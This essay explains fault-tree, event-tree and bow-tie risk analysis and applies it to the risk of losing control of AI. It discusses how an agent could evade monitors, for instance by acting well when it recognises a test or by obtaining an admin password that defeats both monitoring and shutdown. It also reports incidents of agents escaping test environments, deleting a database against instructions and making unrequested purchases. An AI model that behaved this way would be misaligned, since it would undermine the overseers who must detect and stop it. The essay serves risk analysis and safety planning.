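# Fault tree and event tree methods for estimating the probability of loss of human control over AI

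## What fault trees, event trees and barriers are

Fault tree analysis and event tree analysis are engineering methods for working out how an accident could happen and how likely it is. To draw a fault tree, an analyst starts from one unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An event tree starts from something that has gone wrong and works forwards, splitting at each point where the next thing could go well or badly, until every branch ends in an outcome. Both diagrams include barriers, which are safeguards meant to prevent an accident or its worst effects, and much of the work is estimating how often they fail. Engineers call the wider practice probabilistic risk assessment.

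Rausand (2005) traces fault trees to 1962, when Bell Telephone Laboratories used them to check the launch control system of the Minuteman, an American nuclear missile. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA manual by Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), reports that three trees were enough to give an overview of the whole missile. Early in the Apollo programme, a calculation gave such a low probability of getting astronauts to the Moon and back that NASA abandoned numerical risk analysis, and it returned to the practice only after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Nuclear engineers meanwhile adopted both fault trees and event trees, notably in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. In 1981 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Fault Tree Handbook* by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, which other industries later adopted.

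Some researchers now apply these methods to the possibility that humans lose control of AI, meaning that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's effective control. Loss of control has no accident statistics, so researchers have to estimate its probability from smaller events about which people know at least something. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, recommends this approach generally for events that have never occurred, by considering the combinations of events that could lead to them. However, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the classical methods assume engineers can list the ways a system might fail before it does, which is harder to meet for AI systems that work in open-ended settings. The best-known full calculation, from June 2026, gives a 12.8% probability of loss of control by 2070, a figure that later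 sections test.

### Backwards from the event: the fault tree

An office building might have a gas boiler in the basement, sprinklers on every floor and a fire alarm. A fault tree could explain how an explosion might happen in the boiler room. The explosion is called the top event because it sits at the top of the diagram.

For this to happen, gas has to leak, the automatic shut-off valve has to fail to stop it, and something has to ignite the gas. All three are necessary, so the analyst joins them with an AND gate. Two things in the room could ignite the gas, a worn electrical switch or the boiler's pilot flame. Either is enough, so the analyst joins them with an OR gate.

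```
Explosion in the boiler room
└── AND
    ├── Gas leaks
    ├── Shut-off valve fails to stop the leak
    └── Something ignites the gas
        └── OR
            ├── Switch sparks
            └── Pilot flame lights the gas
```

The analyst could go on to ask why the valve fails or why the switch sparks, but at some point it makes sense to stop, usually where there are data or an expert can give a sensible estimate. The causes at that level are called basic events. The four in this tree are the leak, the valve failure, the spark and the flame.

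Reading the tree from the bottom gives the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event. This tree has two, one with the leak, the valve failure and the spark, and the other with the flame instead of the spark. Preventing any one event in a set blocks that route to an explosion. The list is useful even before anyone estimates probabilities. The boiler room has no single-event cut sets, which Stamatelatos and colleagues advise looking for first because each is a single failure that can cause the accident by itself.

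The same manual warns that a fault tree contains only the causes the analyst considers realistic, not every possible cause. If nobody thought of the caretaker who smokes in the basement, the tree omits that cause and the estimate comes out too low.

### The arithmetic of AND and OR

Two rules turn the diagram into a probability. For an AND gate with two inputs, A and B:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

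The last term is a conditional probability, the chance of B given that A has happened. The analyst can replace it with the ordinary probability of B, and write P(A) × P(B), only when A and B are independent, meaning that A makes no difference to the chance of B.

For an OR gate the general rule is to add the two probabilities and subtract the overlap, since otherwise the cases in which both things happen would count twice. If the causes are independent, there is a neater way to get the same answer. The chance that the first does not happen is 1 − p1, the chance that the second does not happen is 1 − p2, and the chance that neither happens is the product of the two. Whatever remains is the chance of at least one:

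P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the boiler room has a 10% chance of a gas leak in a given year, and the valve fails to stop one leak in four. Once gas has built up, the switch ignites it with probability 0.2 and the pilot flame with probability 0.25. The OR gate gives the probability that at least one of them ignites the gas, which is 1 − (0.8 × 0.75) = 0.4. Simply adding the two probabilities would have given 0.45. The AND gate then multiplies the probabilities of a leak, a valve failure and ignition, which gives 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.01, or a 1% chance of an explosion each year.

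The multiplication at the AND gate did not require independence, because the valve's figure was its failure rate given a leak, and the ignition figure was the chance of ignition given a leak that the valve had not stopped. If the analyst had taken the valve's figure from a test on a clean bench, and real leaks tended to happen in corroded pipework where valves also stick, the multiplication would have been wrong.

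Analysts often simplify the calculation by adding up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets. For the boiler room that gives 0.005 + 0.00625 = 0.01125, which is an eighth too high, because the two sets share the leak and the valve failure and so overlap. For independent causes that each have a probability below 0.1, Stamatelatos and colleagues put the error from adding at about ten percent or less, always on the high side. With larger probabilities the error grows, and the sum can exceed 1, the maximum possible probability. Five independent causes at 0.3 each add up to 1.5, while the correct answer is 0.83.

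### Forwards from the event: the event tree

What happens after the explosion depends on whether it starts a fire, whether the sprinklers work and whether the alarm sounds. Rausand works through this case in the lecture slides *Event Tree Analysis*. In the example, explosions occur 0.01 times a year, which matches the result above. (For events this rare, a frequency of 0.01 a year is almost equal to a 1% chance in any one year.) An explosion starts a fire 80% of the time, the sprinklers fail in 1% of fires, and the alarm fails in 0.1%. Multiplying along each branch gives the frequency of each of the five outcomes.

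| Outcome | Calculation | Times per year | Roughly once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled fire, no alarm | 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.001 | 0.00000008 | 12.5 million years |
| Uncontrolled fire, alarm sounds | 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.999 | 0.00008 | 12,500 years |
| Controlled fire, no alarm | 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.99 × 0.001 | 0.0000079 | 126,000 years |
| Controlled fire, alarm sounds | 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.99 × 0.999 | 0.0079 | 126 years |
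| No fire | 0.01 × 0.2 | 0.002 | 500 years |

The five frequencies add up to 0.01 because every explosion ends in exactly one of these ways. The branch without a fire stops early because there is no fire for the sprinklers to put out.

Every probability along a branch is again conditional on what came before it. The 1% for the sprinklers is the share of fires following an explosion in this building in which they fail. If no such figure exists, the analyst can draw a separate fault tree with "sprinklers fail" at the top and use the result. Large studies combine the two methods in this way. Stamatelatos and colleagues note that a full assessment of the Space Shuttle can involve tens of thousands of event sequences and hundreds of fault trees.

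### How often a barrier fails when someone needs it

The shut-off valve is a preventive barrier because it acts before the explosion. The sprinklers and the alarm are mitigative barriers, which limit the harm afterwards. The calculation uses each barrier's probability of failure on demand, which is the share of the occasions when the barrier is needed that it fails. A sprinkler that is out of order for a month without a fire has not failed on demand.

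The NFPA Journal (2022), the magazine of the US National Fire Protection Association, reports that between 2015 and 2019 sprinklers operated in 92% of the fires large enough to set them off, and controlled the fire in 96% of the cases in which they operated. The second percentage is conditional on the first, so the AND rule allows us to multiply them. The product is 88%, so the probability of failure on demand is about 12%. For homes, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Fire Sprinkler Safety for Homeowners* gives somewhat higher figures of 95% and 98% for 2017 to 2021, which leaves a failure probability of 7%.

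The lecture example assumed a 1% chance that the sprinklers fail. Changing only that figure to 12% raises the estimated frequency of an uncontrolled fire in the office building from once in 12,500 years to about once in 1,100 years. Some of the gap between the two figures depends on how failure is defined. The failure rate is 8% if it counts only sprinklers that never came on, and 12% if it also counts those that came on but did not control the fire. Even 12% may be too low for this building, because it comes from fires of all kinds and an explosion can break the sprinkler pipes.

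American fire departments attend around 51,000 fires a year in buildings with sprinklers, so anyone can look up how often sprinklers work. No comparable record exists for safeguards against losing control of AI.

### What independence means

Two events are independent if the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other. Successive coin tosses are independent, but the weather on Monday and the weather on Tuesday are not. Stamatelatos and colleagues give an example of dependent events in a circuit, where an overheating resistor makes a nearby transistor more likely to fail.

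For barriers the difference can be very large. The first row of the table, an uncontrolled fire with no alarm, had a calculated frequency of once in 12.5 million years because the calculation used a failure probability of 0.001 for the alarm whether or not the sprinklers had worked. But suppose that the alarm shares a power supply with the electric pump that feeds the sprinklers, and that half of the alarm's failures happen in power cuts that also stop the pump. Each device is as reliable as before, with the alarm still failing in one fire in a thousand and the sprinklers in one in a hundred. But when the sprinklers fail, the alarm now fails 5% of the time, so the worst outcome becomes fifty times as frequent, once in 250,000 years.

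The separate failure rates of the two devices would not have revealed this. One drawback of event trees, according to Rausand, is that dependencies between systems are easy to overlook. Cross and Youngblood (2018), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for Offshore Applications*, a draft guide for the oil industry, say that the failures along a branch are generally not independent. This is one of their main reasons for breaking each failure down into its causes, where a shared power supply would show up. Paté-Cornell notes that when designing a system, a backup adds protection only to the extent that it fails independently of what it backs up.

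### The bow-tie diagram

Engineers often draw an accident's causes and consequences together in a bow-tie diagram, with the top event in the middle. The causes are on the left, with preventive barriers between them and the top event, and the consequences are on the right, behind the mitigative barriers. For the office building, the leak and the valve are on the left, the explosion is in the middle, and the sprinklers, the alarm and the various kinds of fire are on the right. Cross and Youngblood call any path from the left edge to the right edge one hazardous scenario. To quantify the diagram, an analyst treats the left half as a fault tree and the right half as an event tree.

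The bow-tie is appealing because people with no training in risk analysis can read it. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques that AI developers might borrow from other industries, describes it as one of the simpler and quicker ones, but also as prone to over-simplification and often only making explicit what people already knew. For example, the basic drawing puts the sprinklers and the alarm in separate boxes and doesn't show that they share a power supply.

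*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies the same structure to loss of control over AI, sketching a bow-tie with "Human loses effective control over a powerful AI agent" in the middle. The causes on the left include rapid self-improvement and deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training while it holds other goals. The preventive barriers include limits on computing power and red teaming, where testers try to provoke bad behaviour. On the right, internationally coordinated shutdown and human oversight are the barriers between the event and a global catastrophe. Two inspectors would agree on whether an explosion had taken place in a boiler room, but they might well disagree on whether humans had lost "effective control", and they would have to agree on what the term means before they could give the event a definite probability.

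## Defining loss of control and drawing the fault tree

The definition of loss of control can change its estimated probability more than any later calculation. Under the broadest definitions, loss of control has already happened, so its probability by 2070 is 100%.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) starts from a definition under which developers lose control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does, then narrows its focus to systems that seek power. A policy specialist interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, called the term "poorly defined to date". A chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails is technically a case of loss of control, the same study notes, but estimating the probability of that does not require a fault tree.

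### Whether it has already happened

In mid-2026, AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) got out of closed test environments and reached real computer systems. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) counts three major incidents by early September. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking out of a test environment and breaking into someone else's system, both of which have happened, from full escape, which has not. The AI companies then quickly tightened security, according to *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026).

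Whether these incidents were a loss of control depends on the definition. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, sorts events by how much harm they do and how hard that harm is to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, like human extinction. The report does not count a deviation as loss of control, and sets the upper limit for one at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, based on the US Department of Homeland Security's 2011 threshold for cyberattacks of national importance, adjusted for inflation.

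By this test the 2026 incidents look like deviations, unless they did far more damage than their quick containment suggests. Stix and colleagues classify two earlier cases as deviations. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's production database despite instructions not to change anything. In the other, an agent bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option.

The dollar threshold is less well supported than it appears. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss of control scenarios and could estimate costs for only 12, the lowest being about $30 billion. They inferred that researchers do not use "loss of control" for small events. But the comparison included only scenarios detailed enough to cost, which may have favoured spectacular ones. They also used the same cost estimate to measure both severity and persistence, so the two scales are not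 independent.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by a large group of experts, defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2026 incidents do not count, since the companies regained control without extreme cost. The previous edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses. Stix and colleagues pointed out that this phrase left unclear whether a very costly recovery would count. Under the new definition it does, but the report gives no figure for "extremely costly".

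*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, gives the definition that is hardest to apply. It describes a state in which a system departs so far from its authorised limits that the human operator can no longer prevent or constrain unwanted outcomes, or return the system to an earlier safe state. The 2026 incidents do not count if the operator must have lost all of these abilities, but they probably do if losing any one is enough, because an operator who does not know what an agent is doing cannot prevent it. In a fault tree, the first reading would combine the lost abilities with an AND gate and the second with an OR gate.

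Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5, but do not say which level applies now. Level 1 covers worrying behaviour seen only in research or controlled evaluations, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. A case in which an agent under evaluation gets into someone else's computer does not fit neatly into either level.

### What else the definition has to fix

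A probability of loss of control must also state the period it covers. The 12.8% estimate covers the years to 2070. If the annual risk were constant from 2026, it would be about 0.3%, which gives 3% by 2036 and 21% by 2100. A constant rate is unlikely, however. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management*, describe the danger from superintelligent AI as a race, in which the outcome depends on whether safety measures or the AI arrives first. An estimate therefore needs the probability that each will have arrived by different dates.

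The definition should also specify which systems it covers and whose control is at stake. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues limit their definition to general-purpose AI, mainly language models and the agents built on them, so it excludes a specialised system that runs a power grid. If thieves steal a model and run it on their own computers, its developer has lost control of it, but it is still under human control.

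People could also lose control gradually, by handing over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back. The chapter on loss of control in *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves out this passive kind, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as two separate risks. Separating them is better for a fault tree, because a gradual process has no obvious date on which the top event occurs. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define the endpoint of the gradual process as humanity's permanent loss of meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation, perhaps while remaining prosperous, but nobody alive at the time could be certain that the loss was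 permanent.

Whether the definition of loss of control includes reversible cases affects both the diagram and the probability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI systems escape control by 2070, and that humans would then have a 60% chance of shutting them down at a tolerable cost. If loss of control means any escape, its probability is 20%, and the shutdown is a mitigative barrier on the right-hand side of the bow-tie. If it means an escape that humans cannot reverse at a tolerable cost, its probability is 8%, and the shutdown belongs in the fault tree on the left. An analyst who takes the 8% from another source and applies the shutdown barrier again counts the same safeguard twice and gets 3.2%. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) also separates cases where recovery is extremely costly from those where it is impossible, because they require different preparations.

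A definition that settles these points might read: by the end of 2070, at least one general-purpose AI system keeps operating for thirty days while everyone with authority over it is trying to stop it, and stopping it either costs more than $10 billion or is impossible. The thirty days and the $10 billion are arbitrary, but with limits like these, two people who disagree about AI in general could agree on whether the event had occurred.

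### A tree from 2016

Barrett and Baum drew a detailed fault tree called ASI-PATH in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), which a journal published in 2017. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In the scenario they considered, a "seed" AI that can improve itself produces ever more intelligent successors, a process known as takeoff, until one of them could take over the world if it tried.

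```
Superintelligence causes a global catastrophe
└── AND
    ├── AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity
    │   └── AND
    │       ├── Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible
    │       ├── Humans build a seed AI
    │       └── Containment fails
    └── The superintelligence acts unsafely
        └── AND
            ├── Human attempts to make its goals safe fail
            ├── The AI does not make its own goals safe
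            └── Nothing deters it from acting unsafely
```

The top event is a catastrophe, not loss of control. Barrett and Baum assume, without committing to the view, that humanity losing control of its own destiny is not in itself catastrophic. Loss of control is closer to the left-hand condition in the second layer, where the AI has gained its advantage but may not have used it to do harm.

All the gates in these layers are AND gates, so the catastrophe requires all six conditions in the third layer, and preventing any one of them prevents it. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities for the conditions because they considered the values too uncertain to estimate without much more research. Any estimate for the catastrophe would depend heavily on those values. If each condition had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the probability of catastrophe would be 1.6%. At 80% each, it would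 be 26%.

Below the third layer, the tree gives several ways humans could build a seed AI. They could design AI with human-level general intelligence, which might emerge from a network of simpler AIs or in some other way. They could also build an AI that specializes in AI research, a partial copy of the human brain, or some other new design. Or they could emulate an entire brain, which requires scanning it, translating the scan into a digital model and running the simulation. A last branch covers any other kind of seed AI.

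The containment branch has two parts. The first is limits on takeoff, which can fail in either a fast or a slow takeoff through more hardware, better hardware or better software. The second is containment of the finished superintelligence, which fails if the developers don't use any or if the AI escapes. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the first part "or" the second fails, but use "and" in the next sentence. "And" makes more sense, because either safeguard would be enough to stop the AI from gaining its advantage. If each part fails independently 30% of the time, containment fails 9% of the time with an AND gate and 51% with an OR gate.

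The tree includes three approaches humans might take to make the AI's goals safe. Developers could prove mathematically that the goals are safe, shape them through training during takeoff, or try something else. Each approach can fail in the same five ways: nobody attempts it, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Barrett and Baum draw these five failures once, as a module labelled X, and reuse it under each approach. A second module, Y, appears below each failure and splits it by whether it came before or during takeoff, which gives thirty basic events in total.

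### Gates marked "AND/OR?"

Barrett and Baum also drew a second version of this part of the tree, based on the safety measures that developers might need. Four kinds of measure go into the seed AI before takeoff: safe goals, goals that stay stable, openness to further training, and anything else. Others are applied during takeoff. Barrett and Baum did not know whether one measure would be enough or developers would need them all, so they labelled the two gates "AND/OR?".

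If any one of the four early measures is enough, the early measures fail only when all four fail, which is an AND gate. If developers need all four, the early measures fail when any one fails, which is an OR gate. The choice of gate one level up depends on whether early measures and measures taken during takeoff can substitute for each other. Suppose, for illustration, that each early measure fails independently half the time, and so do the measures taken during takeoff.

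| Early measures | Early and later measures | Probability that the goals are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough | Either is enough | 3% |
| Developers need all four | Either is enough | 47% |
| Any one is enough | Developers need both | 53% |
| Developers need all four | Developers need both | 97% |

Every row uses the same values for the five inputs. Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each combination of gates and including all the combinations in the calculation. Equal weights give an average of 50%, but this single figure doesn't show that almost all of the uncertainty is about which gates connect the inputs, so estimating the inputs more precisely would hardly reduce it.

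### What looks dated

The seed AI is the most dated part of ASI-PATH. The model has only one route to disaster, in which a project builds a system that improves itself into a superintelligence. Even the simpler tree in Barrett and Baum's companion chapter allowed for humans building a superintelligence directly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* concerns general-purpose systems that people are already deploying, and much of its analysis is about what those systems can access, such as cloud computing or payments, and what they have permission to do. It treats automated AI research as something that could speed up a loss of control, so self-improvement is still relevant, but a tree drawn today should not require it. ASI-PATH also gives brain emulation more space than a current tree would, and complete world domination is a much stricter criterion than any of the definitions above.

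The report names three factors that would together allow a loss of control: the AI has the necessary capabilities, it has a propensity to use them to undermine control, and its deployment gives it the opportunity. These factors, joined by an AND gate, would make a more current second layer of the tree. Below the propensity, an OR gate would join two possible causes. Either someone directs the system to undermine control, or the system does so because it is misaligned, meaning its goals conflict with what people intended.

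Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying one set of factors like this for every kind of disaster. For example, people can do severe harm with a system that has very little autonomy, and a tree that requires autonomy everywhere would leave out such cases. A safer design has an OR gate at the top and a separate branch for each route to disaster, as in the 2026 estimate, which starts from six threats. This creates a new difficulty because the same cause can then appear in more than one branch.

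### The same cause in two branches

Suppose a company safeguards an AI agent with both an automatic monitor that blocks harmful actions and a procedure for staff to switch the agent off. Either would be enough to stop it. Each has its own weakness, but both fail if the agent obtains the administrator's password.

```
Agent escapes control
└── AND
    ├── Monitor fails
    │   └── OR
    │       ├── Agent obtains the password
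    │       └── Monitor overlooks the action
    └── Shutdown fails
        └── OR
            ├── Agent obtains the password
            └── Staff react too late
```

If the password event has a probability of 5% and the other two events 10% each, all independent, then calculating gate by gate gives the monitor a failure probability of 1 − (0.95 × 0.9) = 14.5%, and the shutdown the same. Multiplying the two gives 2.1%.

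This is wrong, because the two branches are not independent. They contain the same event. The right approach is to work out the logic before putting in any numbers. Write A for the password, M for the monitor's mistake and S for the slow staff. The tree amounts to (A or M) and (A or S), which expands into four combinations:

- A and A
- A and S
- M and A
- M and S

The first is just A, since the agent needs the password only once. The second and third are unnecessary, because A is enough without S or M. That leaves two minimal cut sets, A alone and M with S. The probability that at least one of them occurs is 1 − (0.95 × 0.99) = 5.95%, nearly three times the first answer.

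The simplification also shows that a single event defeats both safeguards, which was hard to see in the tree. Ignoring the overlap in the boiler room made the estimate slightly too high, but ignoring the shared event here makes the estimate much too low, because the event sits below an AND gate. The same mistake is easy to make with ASI-PATH. One adversary inside a company could sabotage both the mathematical proofs and the training, but the reused module makes this look like separate events under separate approaches.

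Analysts use software to do the algebra for all but small trees. Even the left-hand branch of ASI-PATH has 84 minimal cut sets if the containment gate is an AND. Each combines one of seven ways to build a seed AI, one of six kinds of takeoff and one of two ways for the superintelligence to get past containment. In one cut set, developers make a partial copy of the human brain, the copy rapidly writes better software for itself, and the developers have not used any containment.

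### When adding up the cut sets fails

Adding up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets is called the rare-event approximation. For the agent, it gives 5% + 1% = 6%, which is almost exactly right because the two sets rarely occur together.

With large input probabilities, the sum is far too high, as it was for the five causes that added up to 1.5. Engineers seldom have this problem with valves and pumps that fail once in a thousand times, but it is likely to be common in analyses of AI, because someone who does not know whether superintelligence through self-improvement is possible may well put the probability at 50%.

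Adding the probabilities of cut sets can also overstate the total when each probability is small, if there are enough cut sets. With 84 independent cut sets at 1% each, the sum is 84%, but the chance that at least one occurs is only 57%. Combining the cut sets with the OR rule avoids this. The result never exceeds 100%, and it is exact when the basic events are independent and no two cut sets share one. The OR rule does not help if the basic events tend to occur together, which needs a different treatment.

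### Causes missing from the tree

Analysing a fault tree algebraically cannot reveal a cause that was left out of it. In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice such omissions. They showed participants a fault tree of reasons a car might not start and asked them to estimate the share of starting failures that belonged to each branch. Some participants saw the full tree, which had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for "all other problems". Others saw a version without three of the named branches.

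People who saw the full tree assigned 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". One pruned version left out the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, which together had received 39%. Those failures now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%. A second version left out the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems, and the share rose to 22.7% when it should have risen to 61.1%. Experienced garage mechanics were also insensitive to what was missing. When one branch was split into two, people gave the pair a larger combined share than they had given the single branch.

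Later studies found the effect again. Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988), in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment*, found it in hospitality managers judging why restaurants fail. Researchers agree less about the cause. The simplest explanation is that people do not think of causes the tree leaves out. Hirt and Castellan (1988), in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm*, argued that people also stretch the remaining branches to cover the missing causes, so that someone who sees no "ignition system" branch files a bad spark plug under engine problems. If so, people have forgotten less than the figures suggest.

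Fox and Clemen (2005) gave another explanation in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. They found that people start by dividing the probability equally among the branches they see and then adjust too little. Knowing the subject reduced the bias, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. If this is right, an analyst who draws five branches for misaligned AI and one for human misuse will tend to assign misalignment a higher probability simply because it has more branches.

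The usual fix is to add a branch for "other causes", and ASI-PATH has several. Such a branch keeps the tree logically complete and makes the analyst write down a figure that readers can see and change. But the experiment included one, and people still assigned it far too little probability. The branch also has nothing beneath it, so an analyst cannot tell which barriers would stop an unknown cause, or whether that cause would defeat several barriers at once. It does not correct a wrong gate either. And some accidents happen because parts that each work as intended interact badly, which control-structure analysis covers.

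A better check is to ask people who have not seen the tree to list causes, and to compare the tree with events as they occur. ASI-PATH includes escape from containment only for an AI that takeoff has already made superintelligent. It has no branch for an ordinary agent that gets out of a test environment, as several did in 2026.

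## Adding barriers and tracing the consequences

In a fault tree, a barrier's failure is one more event below an AND gate. For a cause to lead to the top event, the cause has to occur and every barrier on its path has to fail:

P(path) = P(cause) × P(barrier 1 fails) × P(barrier 2 fails) × ...

As with the boiler room valve, each failure probability is conditional on what came before it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer builds an AI system that will try to escape, that safety testing misses the problem half the time, and that containment fails in 30% of the cases that testing missed. The probability of this path is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 3%. The 2026 estimate uses the same formula for its six paths, but assumes that the barriers fail independently.

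Adding barriers lowers the estimate quickly. Five more that each fail half the time would reduce it from 3% to about 0.1%. Because barriers are easy to add to a diagram, engineers have strict rules about which safeguards they can count in the multiplication.

### Layer of protection analysis

The best-developed rules come from layer of protection analysis, a method from the chemical industry. The analyst takes one accident, lists the events that could start it, and multiplies the frequency of each by the failure probabilities of the layers that could stop it. *Extension to Chapter 2. SIL Allocation and Allocation Methods*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, uses the example of a machine whose rotor spins too fast, breaks its casing and kills someone nearby.

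| Starting event | Times per year | Control system | Restricted access | Other mitigation | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed control fails | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Machine loses its load | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Clutch fails | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

A layer marked 1 is assumed to give no protection. The control system gets a 1 in the first row because it can't stop an accident caused by its own failure, but it does count as protection against the other two starting events. The total is 0.0021 deaths a year, or about one every 480 years. The tolerable rate in the example is one death every 100,000 years, so the plant needs another safeguard that fails no more than about once in every 200 times it is needed.

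An analyst who looked only at the first row would have missed more than half of the risk. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, warns that assessing only the worst starting event is likely to underestimate the protection a site needs.

To earn credit, a safeguard has to pass four tests, which GE's *LOPA workflow*, a software manual, attributes to the international standard IEC 61511:

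- Specific: it can prevent or limit this particular accident.
- Independent: it works whatever started the accident and whichever other layers have failed.
- Dependable: it has a failure probability that is low enough and that evidence supports.
- Auditable: people can test it and confirm that it still works.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets stricter criteria in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), which followed the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot. A complete layer has to detect the danger, decide what to do, and act in time. An alarm that sounds when a petrol tank is nearly full only detects the danger. To form a complete layer, it also needs an operator who knows how to respond and a valve or pump the operator can shut off. If the accident began because the tank's gauge failed, an alarm that relies on the same gauge gets no credit. Training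 material from Purdue University adds that an analyst should credit the operator only once, and only if the operator has around 20 minutes to respond.

Analysts usually assign barriers round-number failure probabilities. AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, lists 0.1 for an ordinary control system and 0.01 for a pressure relief valve. Published figures for relief valves range from 0.1 to 0.00001, so the 0.01 is partly a convention. To count as a protection layer, a barrier must reduce risk by a factor of roughly ten or more. In GE's *Safeguards and IPLs*, for example, a low-level alarm qualifies partly because it is available at least 90% of the time. The preventive barriers in the 2026 estimate have central failure probabilities of 40% to 65%, so none of them would qualify, though they could still be worth having because halving a risk is useful.

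Even in the chemical industry, where companies have filled tanks with liquid for many decades, people often apply the rules badly. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven studies of fuel tanks in detail. Some handled dependencies inconsistently, or broke a starting event into steps and assumed without good reason that the steps were independent. Most used some data that were unsuitable or very uncertain.

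### Which AI barriers would earn credit

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* sketches a bow-tie for an AI model that copies itself during or just after training. The controls on the right-hand side include automated alerts for unusual activity, human review, and the suspension of offending accounts. By HSE's test, these three controls form a single barrier, because the alert detects the activity, the reviewer decides what to do and the suspension carries out the decision. If each fails independently 10% of the time, the barrier fails 27% of the time, since any one failure defeats it. Treating them as three separate barriers would give a failure probability of only 0.1%.

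The same problem affects monitoring and shutdown, which people often list as separate safeguards against loss of control. A monitor that only raises an alarm needs someone to act on it, and a shutdown switch needs someone to notice when to use it, so together they make one layer. A monitor that can block an action by itself is a complete layer, but whether the analysis can credit it depends on the threat. The consultancy Primatech notes that a safeguard can qualify in one accident scenario and not in another.

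A blocking monitor could pass all four tests against an agent that takes forbidden actions by mistake, since developers can plant thousands of such actions and count how many it stops. The count is much weaker evidence when the agent is trying to avoid detection, because the agent may choose actions the monitor is worst at catching, or behave well when it recognises a test. The monitor's independence is also doubtful if the monitor is a similar AI model or relies on the agent's own written account of its reasoning. Analysts should not give monitoring credit today against an agent that is trying to get past it.

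Shutdown is easier to justify as a barrier while the system runs only on its developer's computers. Cutting the power is specific to the problem, and staff can rehearse it. The switch is independent if the agent has no access to the controls or to the accounts of the people who operate them. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes similar separation at the particle physics laboratory CERN, where a detector's safety system can put equipment into a safe state independently of the routine controls. A developer with a similar arrangement, a separate means of detection and a record of successful drills could reasonably claim a failure probability of 0.1. Without the record, an outside analyst would have no basis for the figure. The switch no longer counts as a barrier once the agent has copied itself to computers the developer does not control.

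International agreements do not qualify as barriers, because no agreement now in force gives anyone the means to detect an escaping AI system in another country and stop it. Even a strong treaty limiting the computing power available for AI would work mainly by making dangerous systems less common, so its effect belongs in the probability of the cause. Adding the treaty as a barrier too would count it twice. An agreement to coordinate an emergency shutdown could in principle be a barrier, but it would need named people with authority to act, a way to alert them, and rehearsals.

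Shutdown is therefore the only one of the three barriers that an analyst could credit today, and only against a system that has not yet spread.

### Barriers that work too late

When a petrol tank overflows, closing the valve may not prevent an explosion. HSE warns that in still air the vapour cloud can remain explosive for some time after the overflow has stopped, so the valve can close properly and still fail as a barrier.

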